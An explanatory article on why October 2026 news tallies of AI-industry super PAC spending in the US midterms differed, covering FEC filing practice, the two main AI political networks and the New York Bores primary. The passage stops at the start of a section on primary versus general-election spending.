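# Why tallies of AI industry midterm spending differed in October 2026 reporting

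## How outside spending is recorded and who the AI groups are

In late October 2026, two US news outlets gave very different totals for what groups linked to artificial intelligence (AI) had spent on the midterms, the congressional elections held halfway through a president's term. CNBC reported nearly $15 million in general-election races as of October 20. Ten days later, Rouhandeh's *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (2026), a Newsweek analysis, put pro-AI spending across the whole two-year election cycle at over $29 million.

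Newsweek's analysis cites filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the US agency that receives and publishes federal campaign-finance reports. An earlier CNBC tally, in *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), also used FEC data. Tallies based on these records can still differ widely, mostly because the records contain less information than one might expect.

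Most of the money at issue passes through super PACs. A political action committee, or PAC, raises money to influence elections. A super PAC is a PAC that may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies, unions and other PACs, as Koltai (2026) explains in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. It may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them, but it can buy its own advertising to support them, which is legally known as an independent expenditure.

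The FEC's *Making independent expenditures* sets out two conditions for an independent expenditure. First, the advertisement must expressly urge the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate. A slogan such as "Smith for Congress" meets this condition, and so does any ad that a reasonable person could read only as a call to elect or defeat someone, whatever the advertiser intended. The ad need not name the candidate, since "your Congressman" is clear enough. Second, the spender must not have consulted or cooperated with the candidate, the campaign or a political party. Like super PACs, individuals, companies, unions and other groups can make independent expenditures and must report them.

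Three other kinds of political money are easy to mix up with independent expenditures:

- **Contributions.** A contribution goes to the candidate's own campaign, which then decides how to use it, and federal law caps the amount. Independent expenditures have no cap. If a group works out an ad with the campaign, however, the FEC can treat the ad as coordinated, and its cost then counts against the contribution limit.
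- **Transfers.** A transfer moves money from one committee to another and buys no advertising. Leading the Future, the biggest pro-AI super PAC, works mostly this way. It had disbursed about $52 million by the start of November, according to Koltai, of which $20 million went to each of two sister super PACs that run the ads. Anyone who added that $40 million to the price of the ads it paid for would be counting the same dollars twice.
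- **Issue advertising.** A nonprofit can pay for ads that praise American AI, or warn about it, without asking anybody to vote for or against a candidate. These ads are not independent expenditures, whatever they cost, and a tally of independent expenditures leaves them out.

### One entry in the FEC's records

A super PAC lists its independent expenditures on a form called Schedule E, both in its regular reports and, when the sums are large enough, in notices due within 24 or 48 hours. American Mission's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), for example, covers a single payment supporting Clay Fuller, a Republican running for the House of Representatives in Georgia. American Mission is one of Leading the Future's two sister super PACs.

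| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Spender | American Mission, committee C00916692 |
| Payee | Summit Ridge Media Group LLC, Reno, Nevada |
| Purpose | Media placement / text messaging |
| Amount | $250,000 |
| Date of payment or obligation | March 31, 2026 |
| Date the public first saw it | April 2, 2026 |
| Date signed | April 3, 2026 |
| Candidate and office | Clay Fuller, House, Georgia, 14th district |
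| Support or oppose | Support |
| Election | Special 2026 |
| Running total for this election and office | $686,580 |

The treasurer also certifies, under penalty of perjury, that nobody coordinated the spending with a candidate or party.

Transformer, a publication that covers AI politics, keeps a public tracker of these entries. It lists two earlier American Mission payments for Fuller, both dated March 20, of $341,943 and $94,637. Adding the $250,000 gives $686,580, which matches the running total exactly. An outsider can therefore reconstruct a committee's spending on a race from its individual entries.

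News reports of spending can differ from the filings. In March The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) wrote that Leading the Future was spending $500,000 on a pro-Fuller ad. The filings name American Mission as the spender, and the two March 20 payments total $436,580. The newspaper was describing a plan and naming the parent group, as reporters often do. But a researcher who searched the FEC's independent expenditures for "Leading the Future" that spring would have found nothing. In a complaint to the FEC, the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center (2026) noted that Leading the Future itself had reported no independent expenditures as of late April.

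The election field needs more care than the others, because voters can be asked to fill the same seat several times in one year. There are four kinds of election to keep apart:

- A *primary* chooses a party's nominee.
- A *runoff* is a second round between the leading candidates, which some states hold when nobody wins the first round outright.
- A *special election* fills a seat that falls vacant before the term is over.
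- The *general election*, on November 3, 2026, decides who sits in the next Congress.

A group can start spending at any of these points. Tom Sell, a Texas Republican, won 40% of the vote in the March primary, not enough to avoid a runoff. American Mission stayed out of the primary but spent about $579,000 on Sell in the first weeks of the runoff, The Texas Tribune reported.

Fuller's race was harder to classify because it was a special election, held to fill the seat that Marjorie Taylor Greene had left. Candidates of all parties ran on one ballot on March 10, and Fuller and the Democrat, Shawn Harris, advanced to what Ballotpedia's *Clayton Fuller* calls a "special general runoff". American Mission wrote "special 2026" on its form. Conservatives for American Excellence, an unrelated group that reported spending on the same contest in the same week, wrote "special runoff-2026" in its *24/48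 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). Filers choose the wording, and both labels are defensible. All three of American Mission's payments came after March 10, so they were for the runoff, although its label doesn't mention one. Anyone sorting payments into "primary" and "general" would have to decide by hand where the $686,580 belongs.

Published summaries can also combine spending from different stages of an election. Citation Needed, which runs another tracker of technology money in politics, gives a single figure of $330,084 for American Mission's support of Barry Moore, a Republican Senate candidate, across a primary, a primary runoff and the general election. Readers have to go back to the separate entries to split that figure by stage.

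The form has no field for the spender's cause. The Fuller entry doesn't contain the letters "AI", and its stated purpose, "media placement / text messaging", could describe almost any campaign spending. The payee doesn't indicate the cause either. The Campaign Legal Center's complaint alleges that Summit Ridge Media Group and a similar company, both formed on October 30, 2025 and both using mail centers in Nevada as addresses, are shells that hide the vendors who make and place the ads. If the allegation is right, the public doesn't know who received the money, but the amounts would be unaffected.

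The content of the ads doesn't reliably identify AI industry spending either. The pro-Fuller ad that the Atlanta paper described was about Donald Trump's endorsement. Koltai found that Leading the Future's money had funded two ads that didn't mention AI. One called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior", and the other praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA".

There is no official total for spending by AI groups, so anyone who wants one must first decide which committees count as AI groups and then add up what those committees reported. Transformer's tracker, for example, applies its own label, "pro-innovation" or "pro-safety", to every payment. In mid-April 2026 it showed $11.71 million in AI-focused super PAC spending, of which $8.15 million was labeled pro-innovation and $3.56 million pro-safety. A writer who counted only the pro-innovation spending as "AI money" would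 have reported a figure 30% lower from the same data.

### The two main networks

Two networks appear on nearly every such list. Each has a central organization that collects money, a super PAC that backs Democrats, and a super PAC that backs Republicans.

Leading the Future, the first of the AI groups, registered with the FEC on August 15, 2025. Nearly all its money comes from a handful of people and one firm. The Campaign Legal Center's complaint lists $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and $25 million from each of its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million. These contributions total $125 million, four fifths of it from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. The AI company Perplexity gave another $100,000.

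The $125 million figure often cited in coverage of the midterms measures donations. The complaint opens by saying that investors "spent over $125 million funding a network", which is true of the investors, but the network itself had spent far less than that on ads. By Koltai's figures, well over half of the money was still in Leading the Future's account in early November.

The network wants one national set of AI rules instead of separate state rules, and it opposes regulation that it says would stifle innovation. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, present this as a matter of economic security and competition with China, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Think Big supports Democrats who share this view, and American Mission supports Republicans who do. Their mission statements are almost identical. The network is modeled on Fairshake, a super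 PAC through which the cryptocurrency industry spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections to reward friends and punish opponents in both parties.

Other branches include Build American AI, a nonprofit organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. Such nonprofits may do some political work and generally don't have to name their donors. Another branch, American Mission Florida, is a state committee that has backed a candidate for governor, and a count of federal races would leave out that spending. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* also lists a later group, Building the Future, which the same backers set up to support candidates who favor data centers.

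The Public First network started some months after Leading the Future, to counter it. The network centers on Public First Action, another 501(c)(4), which is led by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. According to The Texas Tribune, its priorities include keeping the states' power to regulate AI, protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, and requiring developers of advanced AI to tell the authorities in advance what they are doing. The network includes three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC backs Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC backs Republicans, and Public First PAC is bipartisan.

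The best-known backer is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has given Public First Action $40 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to Public First PAC, a super PAC. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported that Public First PAC also received more than $2 million from employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. OpenAI's president and some of its employees therefore funded opposing sides.

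Anthropic's corporate money is harder to trace. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the company stipulated that its gift to the nonprofit Public First Action not be used on elections. Yet FEC filings show that the nonprofit gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values PAC and $1 million to Public First PAC. If it kept to the condition, that $24.3 million came from other donors, whom it doesn't have to name.

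Public First PAC, like Leading the Future, mainly passes money to other PACs. Of the $4.4 million it had disbursed by early November, $4 million went to Jobs and Democracy PAC and $300,000 to Defending Our Values PAC. By Koltai's figures, the network's Democratic and Republican arms received a combined total of about $27.6 million from inside the network, compared with $40 million for Think Big and American Mission. The two sides are closer in size than the fundraising headlines suggest.

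Outlets use different names for the two camps. Newsweek calls groups like Leading the Future "pro-AI" or "AI boosters" and groups like Public First "AI skeptics," while Transformer calls them "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety," respectively. The Public First network's largest known donor builds some of the most capable AI models in the world, so "skeptic" is an odd label for that network. For the same reason, "AI industry spending" could fairly cover one network or both.

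Several smaller groups appear on some lists but not others. They include the super PACs that Meta funds, largely for state races, which Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* describes. Another is You Can Push Back, through which the crypto investor Chris Larsen had spent nearly $2 million on one New York primary by the time Michigan Public published *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). The others are Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by tech workers, and Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit supported by the White House adviser David Sacks.

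## What CNBC and Newsweek each counted

In October, Newsweek split its pro-AI total by party and gave a separate total for the other camp. CNBC's October figure was nearly $15 million for general-election races through October 20. It is unknown which committees CNBC included, what data source it used, how it treated nonprofits, or how the total divided between parties, races or camps. CNBC's July count is much better documented, and comparing CNBC's two counts shows that the October one must be narrower.

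### CNBC in July and October

On July 9 CNBC reported that the two biggest AI political action committees had put at least $44 million into 40 House and Senate candidates by the end of June. That total combined more than $24 million for Leading the Future and $20 million for Public First Action. CNBC used "committees" loosely, since Public First Action is itself a nonprofit, and the figures evidently describe whole networks.

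CNBC's phrase "into 40 candidates" was also imprecise, since some of the money paid for attacks. Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates and opposed one, Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly who helped lead the state's main AI law, the RAISE Act. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, including the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Bores was running. Those numbers add up to 40, which suggests that CNBC counted Bores twice, once as a candidate opposed by Leading the Future and once as a candidate backed by Public First. This is only a guess from the arithmetic, because the networks may have overlapped elsewhere or backed two people in one race, but the dollar total is the same either way.

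Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, a third of its total. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) put Public First's spending in support of him at about $15 million. On those figures, roughly half of the $44 million went into one primary, which Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June.

Another tally from about the same time supports the July total. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that AI-focused super PACs had spent $43.3 million on congressional races, citing OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks campaign spending. The comparison is inexact because OpenSecrets presumably used its own list of groups, and the date of the figure is uncertain, since the article first appeared on June 22 and was updated on July 14. Still, the two totals are within 2% of each other, so large disagreements between tallies are more likely to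 come from what people choose to count than from faults in the FEC's data.

CNBC also reported that the two groups had raised more than $200 million, based on totals the groups supplied. Leading the Future reported $125 million, and Public First Action reported $80 million through June. On the same day, The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026) cited CNBC for the claim that spending ran "into the hundreds of millions across the sector". But by CNBC's count, the two groups had spent less than a quarter of what they had raised. The Next Web also mentioned a pledge of around $100 million from Innovation Council Action, which isn't spending either. Summaries can change the meaning of a CNBC figure within hours of publication, which is a good reason not to reconstruct the October count from them.

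The July figure is about three times the October one. A committee's total for the cycle doesn't fall that much, because only refunds and corrections reduce it, so the October count must leave out money that the July count included. The obvious reason is the stage of the election. CNBC described Leading the Future's $24 million as spending on primary races, while the October figure covers general-election races, so the two counts may hardly overlap.

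If CNBC counted the same two networks both times, its figures add up to about $59 million, not including spending on primaries held after June. But CNBC may have changed its list of groups between July and October, and the July article doesn't rule that out.

There is a good case for counting only general-election spending in late October. The primaries were over by then, and money spent on Bores could not affect who won on November 3. Readers who saw a whole-cycle total two weeks before the election could easily mistake it for the size of the current ad campaign. A general-election total also shows changes in tactics that a whole-cycle total would hide, because a running total can only go up. Sledge, writing for The Intercept, found that AI super PACs had cut back sharply on congressional races after the primaries.

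Someone who wants to know who is trying to sway November's result should therefore start with a figure like CNBC's, though it is still a rough measure. According to Stan, who cites WIRED, Leading the Future ended up spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. An ad for a candidate who is going to win anyway probably does more to win or keep an ally in Congress than to change the result.

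A general-election count has the reverse problem because it leaves out primaries. New York's 12th district is heavily Democratic, so its June primary, the most expensive AI fight of the year, effectively chose its next representative.

### Newsweek's two camps

Rouhandeh was writing about candidates and their positions. In September, Newsweek had scored every member of Congress on their AI record, from one for a skeptic to five for a booster. The October 30 article also covered which candidates each camp was spending money to help or defeat.

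It reported that pro-AI groups had made over $29 million in independent expenditures during the cycle. The total leaves out 501(c)(4) nonprofits, and Rouhandeh warned that it was probably "the tip of the iceberg". The article calls the money "direct spending on candidates" and says candidates "received" it, but none of it was contributed to their campaigns.

Pro-AI groups spent $18.5 million on races involving Republicans they had an interest in and $11 million on races involving Democrats they had an interest in, which the article describes as spending "on" each party. The total of $29.5 million is consistent with "over $29 million", and the Republican share is about 63%. The biggest beneficiary was Darline Graham of South Carolina, who in July filled the Senate seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham. Booster groups spent $4.5 million on her, more than three times what they spent on any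 other candidate.

Newsweek separately counted a further $21 million spent by AI-skeptic groups. About $11 million of it supported candidates and nearly $10 million opposed them. Of the opposition money, $9 million was spent attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. The main target was Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican who was trailing former Democratic senator Sherrod Brown in the polls.

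Newsweek's figures for the two camps add up to about $50 million. That total is the closer match for CNBC's July count, which also combined both networks, though Newsweek didn't use it as its headline figure. CNBC's October total is about half of Newsweek's pro-AI figure and less than a third of the combined total.

CNBC's July article offers some support for adding the two camps' spending together. Both networks want to shape the first national law on AI, both accept some safeguards, and they overlap on issues such as protecting children online. Leading the Future even supported the final, weaker version of the RAISE Act while still opposing Bores. Including both camps makes sense if the goal is to measure how much money connected with AI is flowing into elections.

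But the two networks also spent millions against each other in New York. Adding those sums together shows how expensive the fight was, but not how strong either side is. Newsweek's separate totals are better for seeing what the pro-AI side has put into politics, and they also show how differently the camps behaved. Nearly half of the skeptics' money went to opposing candidates, while the pro-AI groups spent mostly to support candidates.

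Counting the whole cycle makes sense because the law that the pro-AI groups want would need votes in the next Congress. A supporter who won a contested primary and then an easy general election has the same vote as one who won a close general election. By the end of June, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, according to CNBC. If Leading the Future had stopped spending then, it would still have had a considerable stake in the next Congress, but a general-election count would have included none of its spending.

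A total for "pro-AI" spending measures what one set of groups spent. It doesn't show that the candidates they helped hold very different views from the ones their opponents attacked. Husted, the skeptics' main target, had a middling score of 3.2 on data centers and had sponsored a bill to protect households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that AI data centers need. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat whom the pro-AI groups favored, scored 3.4 overall.

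### The missing New York money

Newsweek's figures are consistent with one another but conflict with other sources' reporting on the New York primary. Stan attributes $15 million to Public First's support for Bores, which is more than the $11 million Rouhandeh gives for all skeptic groups' support of all candidates.

Even a lower estimate puts Public First's spending on Bores above Newsweek's total. Sledge estimated the two networks' combined spending on him at $21.3 million, of which about $8.1 million came from Leading the Future, leaving around $13 million for Public First. Newsweek also reported that only two candidates had more than $1 million in support from skeptic groups: Representative Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, and Carlos De La Cruz Jr., a Texas Republican. Bores should have topped that list by a wide margin.

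The most likely explanation is that Newsweek counted only candidates still in the running. That would fit an article about the midterm candidates attracting the most money, published four days before the election. It would also explain why the skeptics' total is so low, because CNBC reported that, as of July, Bores was the only candidate backed by Public First who had lost.

This is an inference, since the article doesn't mention any such rule. Newsweek may instead have missed a set of filings. The article contains small mistakes. It places Foushee in California, though she represents a district in North Carolina, and it calls Graham's opponent Amy Andrews, though her first name is Annie. These mistakes don't show that the totals are wrong, but they are a reason not to read too much into the exact wording.

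If Newsweek dropped the losing candidates, the $8.1 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores is probably missing from the pro-AI total too. This matters for the split between the parties:

- **If the $8.1 million is included**, it belongs to the $11 million spent "on Democrats", because Bores is a Democrat. Only about $3 million is then left for helping Democrats, compared with as much as $18.5 million for helping Republicans.
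- **If it is left out**, the whole $11 million could have gone toward helping Democrats. Torres was the only Democrat with more than $1 million in pro-AI support, and he must have had less than $1.5 million, since Graham's $4.5 million was over three times anyone else's. At least $9.5 million would then have gone to other Democrats at no more than $1 million each, so there must have been at least ten of them.

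The network had already backed 28 candidates by June, so it could plausibly have backed ten or more Democrats. The figures therefore fit either reading, and the $11 million needs a caveat if used as a measure of support for Democrats.

Adding back the New York money gives a rough sense of how much may be missing. It would raise the pro-AI total from $29.5 million to about $37.6 million, and the skeptics' total from $21 million to between $34 million and $36 million, depending on the estimate. The combined total would be roughly $72 million to $74 million.

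Two days after the election, Stan reported that AI super PACs had spent $79 million on House and Senate races during the cycle, based on the tracker run by Molly White of Citation Needed. Counting the New York money leaves a gap of $5 million to $7 million, which late spending and a few extra groups could easily explain. Without that money, the gap would be more than $28 million, which is much harder to explain that way. Newsweek's combined total for the whole cycle is also slightly below the $50.7 million that Sledge found the two main networks had spent on primaries alone.

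"Over $29 million" is therefore best read as a low figure for pro-AI spending, probably limited to candidates who could still win a seat. It is a reasonable measure of how much one side has invested in the next Congress, but a poor measure of that side's total election spending because it probably omits the most expensive race of the cycle.

### The counts side by side

The $14 million difference between Newsweek's $29 million and CNBC's $15 million can be treated as primary spending only if CNBC counted the same pro-AI groups as Newsweek, and no others, up to the same date. If CNBC combined both camps in October, as it had in July, some of its $15 million was spending by AI skeptics, which Newsweek's $29 million did not include.

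The same race can also make up a much larger share of one total than of the other. The $4.5 million spent for Graham in his Senate race is about 15% of Newsweek's pro-AI total. It would be about 30% of CNBC's October total if CNBC included the super PACs that spent it and counted all of it as general-election money.

The table lists what is known about each count. Newsweek has two rows because it kept the camps apart.

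| Count | Total | Stage | Groups | Kind of money | Cut-off date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNBC, July | At least $44 million | Mostly or entirely primaries | Leading the Future and Public First networks | Spending for and against House and Senate candidates, from FEC data | End of June |
| CNBC, October | Nearly $15 million | General election | Unknown | Unknown | October 20 |
| Newsweek, pro-AI | Over $29 million | Whole cycle, probably without the Bores race | "AI booster" groups; full list unknown | Independent expenditures, without 501(c)(4) groups | Unknown; the article cites third-quarter filings |
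| Newsweek, AI-skeptic | $21 million | Whole cycle, apparently without the Bores race | "AI skeptic" groups; full list unknown | Spending for and against candidates; treatment of 501(c)(4) groups unknown | Unknown; the article cites third-quarter filings |

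## Primaries or general election

Most of the AI money in the 2026 midterms went into primaries. The best evidence is Sledge's October 29 analysis in The Intercept. Sledge combined FEC records with independent ratings of how close each race was, and found that the two main networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries.

The general-election figures are much smaller. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a second-hand summary of Sledge's article, gives $7.4 million for the Leading the Future network and $1.1 million for the Public First network as of October 26. The sum, $8.5 million, matches the total in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), a podcast page from the following day. By these figures, about 86% of the networks' spending went to primaries.

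The race ratings matter because many general-election races are not in doubt. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, which would be about $3 million of the $59.2 million total. Bot Mutiny reported that 31% of Leading the Future's $7.4 million, or about $2.3 million, went to races that the analytics site FiftyPlusOne considered competitive. The network's only such race was the one in which it backed Darline Graham, and Newsweek gave a higher figure for Graham.

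### Why the networks held back

In July Axios reported that Leading the Future still had $31.5 million after passing $20 million to its affiliates, and suggested that the biggest spending might lie ahead. Jenkins (2026), in the Arizona Capitol Times article *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, reported that Public First Action announced $15 million that same month to help a dozen Republican members of Congress. Yet the Public First network reported no general-election spending until a few days before October 26. Some of the promised money may have paid for issue ads instead.

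Leading the Future's network had $34 million in cash as of its most recent reports, more than four times what it had spent on the general election.

The most common explanation is public hostility to AI. Rick Claypool, a research director at the watchdog group Public Citizen, told Sledge that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout" and how much people fear that AI will take their jobs. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC was backing that candidate.

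That poll warrants caution, partly because Guardrails Alliance, which opposes Leading the Future, commissioned it. The question also assumes that voters know who paid for the ads, but researchers cited by Jenkins say most AI-funded ads don't discuss AI. The poll is better evidence of why a candidate might not want the money than of how many votes the candidate would lose by taking it.

Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, a spokesperson for Public First, gave a different explanation, saying that Leading the Future's biggest backers were "walking away". This claim needs more support, since it comes from a rival and Leading the Future had plenty of cash. Leading the Future didn't respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

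Sledge suggested on the podcast that another motive is to gain a few allies in safe seats, who may be enough to block regulation. This would take less money than trying to decide close races.

Single-issue groups also prefer primaries because they face less competition there. Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) notes that the two parties' main super PACs, the only groups that can match this kind of spending, rarely put large sums into primaries. Americans for Financial Reform's *Big tech and crypto money is flooding the midterm elections* says that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future is modeled, spends heavily in the primary of whichever party is likely to win the seat.

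But Fairshake also spent heavily in contested general elections in 2024, including on the Ohio Senate race, and Americans for Financial Reform expected the AI groups to do the same in 2026. Fairshake's method explains the heavy spending in primaries but not the low spending in the fall. Public hostility is a more plausible reason for the low fall spending, although the evidence comes mostly from critics and rivals.

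### The Bores race

The Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, accounts for $21.3 million of the $50.7 million that Sledge counted, or 42%. The incumbent, Jerry Nadler, was retiring. Alex Bores, a member of the State Assembly and a former employee of the data company Palantir, entered the race in October 2025.

Bores had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, set out to defeat him. In an early ad, it argued that laws like his would produce a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to an NPR story carried by KERA News, *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's Democratic arm, defended him.

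In March, Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* put spending on Bores's race at $2.55 million, of which $602,208 supported him. Each side shared a poll that seemed to show its ads were working, but the results differed starkly. By early June, four PACs had spent $9.67 million on the race, $5.50 million for Bores and $4.17 million against him.

The total then nearly tripled in the last 18 days before the vote. Jobs and Democracy PAC's June 10 filing shows cumulative payments of about $3.9 million through June 5. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* puts the PAC's final spending on Bores at $15.03 million, so about $11 million came after that date. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* lists payments from those weeks for television, online and newspaper ads, digital billboards and a billboard on a truck. Think Big's spending roughly doubled over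 the same period, to $8.16 million.

Bores finished second on June 23, behind Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member, and ahead of Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act but didn't face the same attacks from the industry, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters wanted AI regulation.

Think Big's ads may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Calvin credited the backlash with bringing him within a few thousand votes of winning. Asked about the loss, Leading the Future's Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework for AI. But pro-Bores groups were spending heavily over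 the same period, so it is hard to separate the effect of their ads from that of a backlash.

Molly White, who runs Citation Needed's tracker, told NPR that one reason to spend so much on a single seat was that the winning side could use the result to warn other candidates. She said a junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that the New York race was the only one so far in which the two camps had fought each other. Its total includes money from both camps, while totals for other races usually reflect only one camp's spending.

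### Four totals for one race

Published totals for the race range from $21.3 million to more than $29 million:

| Source | Total | Whose spending |
|---|---|---|
| Sledge | $21.3 million | The two main networks |
| KERA News (NPR) | More than $23 million | Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Jenkins | About $27 million | Leading the Future and three PACs supporting Bores |
| KERA News (NPR) | More than $29 million | AI and tech groups |

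The first two totals cover the same networks but differ by about $2 million, probably because the sources give different figures for Jobs and Democracy PAC's spending on Bores. Jenkins, citing Tech Influence Watch, reports $13 million, while Transformer reports $15.03 million. Adding Think Big's $8.16 million gives about $21.2 million and $23.2 million respectively, very close to the two published totals.

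Repeated entries may explain the discrepancy. Citation Needed's list shows six payments by Jobs and Democracy PAC of exactly $294,142 between June 15 and 17, and five of exactly $114,285 on June 16. These could be separate purchases, or the PAC may have reported some purchases more than once. A tracker that removed duplicates would then show a lower total. This is a guess, and checking it would require comparing the original filings.

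Jenkins' total also counts other groups. It combines $8 million spent against Bores with nearly $19 million spent for him by three PACs, presumably Jobs and Democracy PAC, Guardrails Alliance and You Can Push Back. Guardrails Alliance spent $285,000, and KERA News gives $3.3 million for You Can Push Back. The three PACs' spending comes to $18.6 million if Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15 million, but only $16.6 million if it spent the $13 million that Jenkins gives elsewhere in the article. The $15 million figure therefore fits the total of nearly $19 million better.

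NPR's largest total covers "AI and tech groups", a wider category, which probably explains the remaining difference of about $2 million. Part of that difference may be Dream NYC, a pro-Bores PAC that Transformer listed at $581,549 in early June. An old total also remains in the updated NPR story, where a photo caption gives the two networks' spending as more than $15 million and the text below it says more than $23 million.

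NPR and Newsweek both reported $29 million, but they counted different spending. NPR counted money spent for and against one candidate, Bores, in one primary, and about two thirds or more of it supported him. Newsweek counted pro-AI groups' spending on races across the country. The only money that could be in both figures is the $8.16 million that Think Big spent against Bores, and it probably isn't.

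### Whether Newsweek's totals include New York

Public First's spending on Bores was larger than all the skeptic support that Rouhandeh reported, so Newsweek's skeptic figures can't include the race. An earlier tally also suggests that Newsweek excluded it. In late June Fortune, citing Transformer, reported that pro-safety PACs had already spent nearly $28 million. Newsweek's total for skeptics four months later was $21 million.

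Newsweek's figure of $11 million spent by the pro-AI side "on Democrats" does not include the attacks on Bores, although the wording alone leaves this unclear. Citation Needed reported that by early July the Leading the Future network had already spent $7.2 million supporting Democrats and $8 million opposing them. The total, $15.2 million, is well over what Newsweek reported for the whole cycle.

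The next table uses later tracker data for a more direct test. It compares three of Newsweek's figures with what the two main networks reported, first without the Bores race and then with it.

| Newsweek's figure | Without Bores | With Bores |
|---|---|---|
| $18.5 million, pro-AI, on Republicans | $18.8 million | $18.8 million |
| $11 million, pro-AI, on Democrats | $10.6 million | $18.8 million |
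| $11 million, AI-skeptic support | $10.7 million | $25.8 million |

The Republican row is the sum of two Citation Needed figures, $16.3 million from American Mission and $2.5 million from Building the Future. The Democratic row uses the $18.79 million total in Transformer's *Think Big*. The skeptic row combines Jobs and Democracy PAC's support for candidates with the $7.88 million in Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*, on the assumption that all of the $7.88 million was support. Citation Needed's early-July figures suggest that nearly all of it was, at least up to then.

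The close match is partly luck. Transformer's figures run to December 1, a month after Newsweek's article, and Newsweek may have counted other groups. Leading the Future's general-election spending was $7.4 million on October 26 and eventually reached about $10 million, so the pro-AI figures could have been $2 million or $3 million lower when Newsweek counted. But errors of that size are much smaller than the missing $8 million and $15 million.

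It is harder to say why the Bores race is missing. There are several possible readings.

Newsweek's tally included primary money, because the candidates it named had received money long before the general election. Its article named Carlos De La Cruz and Valerie Foushee as the skeptics' two main beneficiaries. Transformer lists $1.49 million supporting De La Cruz in a Texas primary and $1.62 million for Foushee, of North Carolina, with payments dated as early as February.

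**Newsweek left out candidates who had lost their primaries.** This would explain why it omitted Bores and why it named Ritchie Torres as the only Democrat with more than $1 million from pro-AI groups, even though Think Big had spent $1,430,036 on Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost an Illinois primary.

But that explanation doesn't account for Melissa Bean. Citation Needed records that Think Big spent $1,138,421 supporting Bean in another Illinois primary, which she won, and she was on the November ballot. The payments were also early enough to count, since Think Big's February filing shows $555,568 each for Bean and Jackson on February 13. Ben McAdams, the Democratic nominee in Utah whose Think Big ad Koltai described, is a weaker counterexample because his total, which reached $1.13 million by December, may have been below $1 million when Newsweek counted.

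Leaving out Jackson would also reduce Think Big's support for Democrats from $10.6 million to $9.2 million, which is further from Newsweek's $11 million.

Newsweek's sentence about Torres may cover only sitting members of Congress. Newsweek had scored sitting members on AI in September, and Torres is the only sitting Democrat on Think Big's list with more than $1 million. Bean, Jackson and McAdams are all former members. This could explain the sentence but not the totals, because Think Big spent only about $6 million on sitting Democrats, so the $11 million must include other people. Newsweek's sentence about the skeptics also named De La Cruz, who wasn't in Congress.

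The pro-AI total may cover only support for candidates. It would then correctly leave out the attacks on Bores and include the money for Jackson and Bean. Newsweek's article describes spending on preferred candidates as the larger part of the total. But the skeptics' money for Bores was support, so this would not explain why that money is missing.

The explanation that best fits all three totals is that Newsweek left out only the Bores race. Rouhandeh might have removed it deliberately as an unusual case or missed it by accident. The omission doesn't explain the sentence about Torres, which may be wrong or may have come from a narrower list.

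Newsweek's totals therefore appear to leave out the Bores race, but there isn't enough evidence to say that they leave out every defeated candidate. Whether they do makes a small difference to any correction. If they also leave out the money spent on Jackson, the corrected pro-AI total is about $1.4 million higher, plus whatever the groups spent on other losing candidates.

### How much of the gap the stage explains

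Newsweek's pro-AI total is about $14.5 million higher than CNBC's October figure. Whether primary spending could explain the difference depends on how much of Newsweek's total was spent on primaries.

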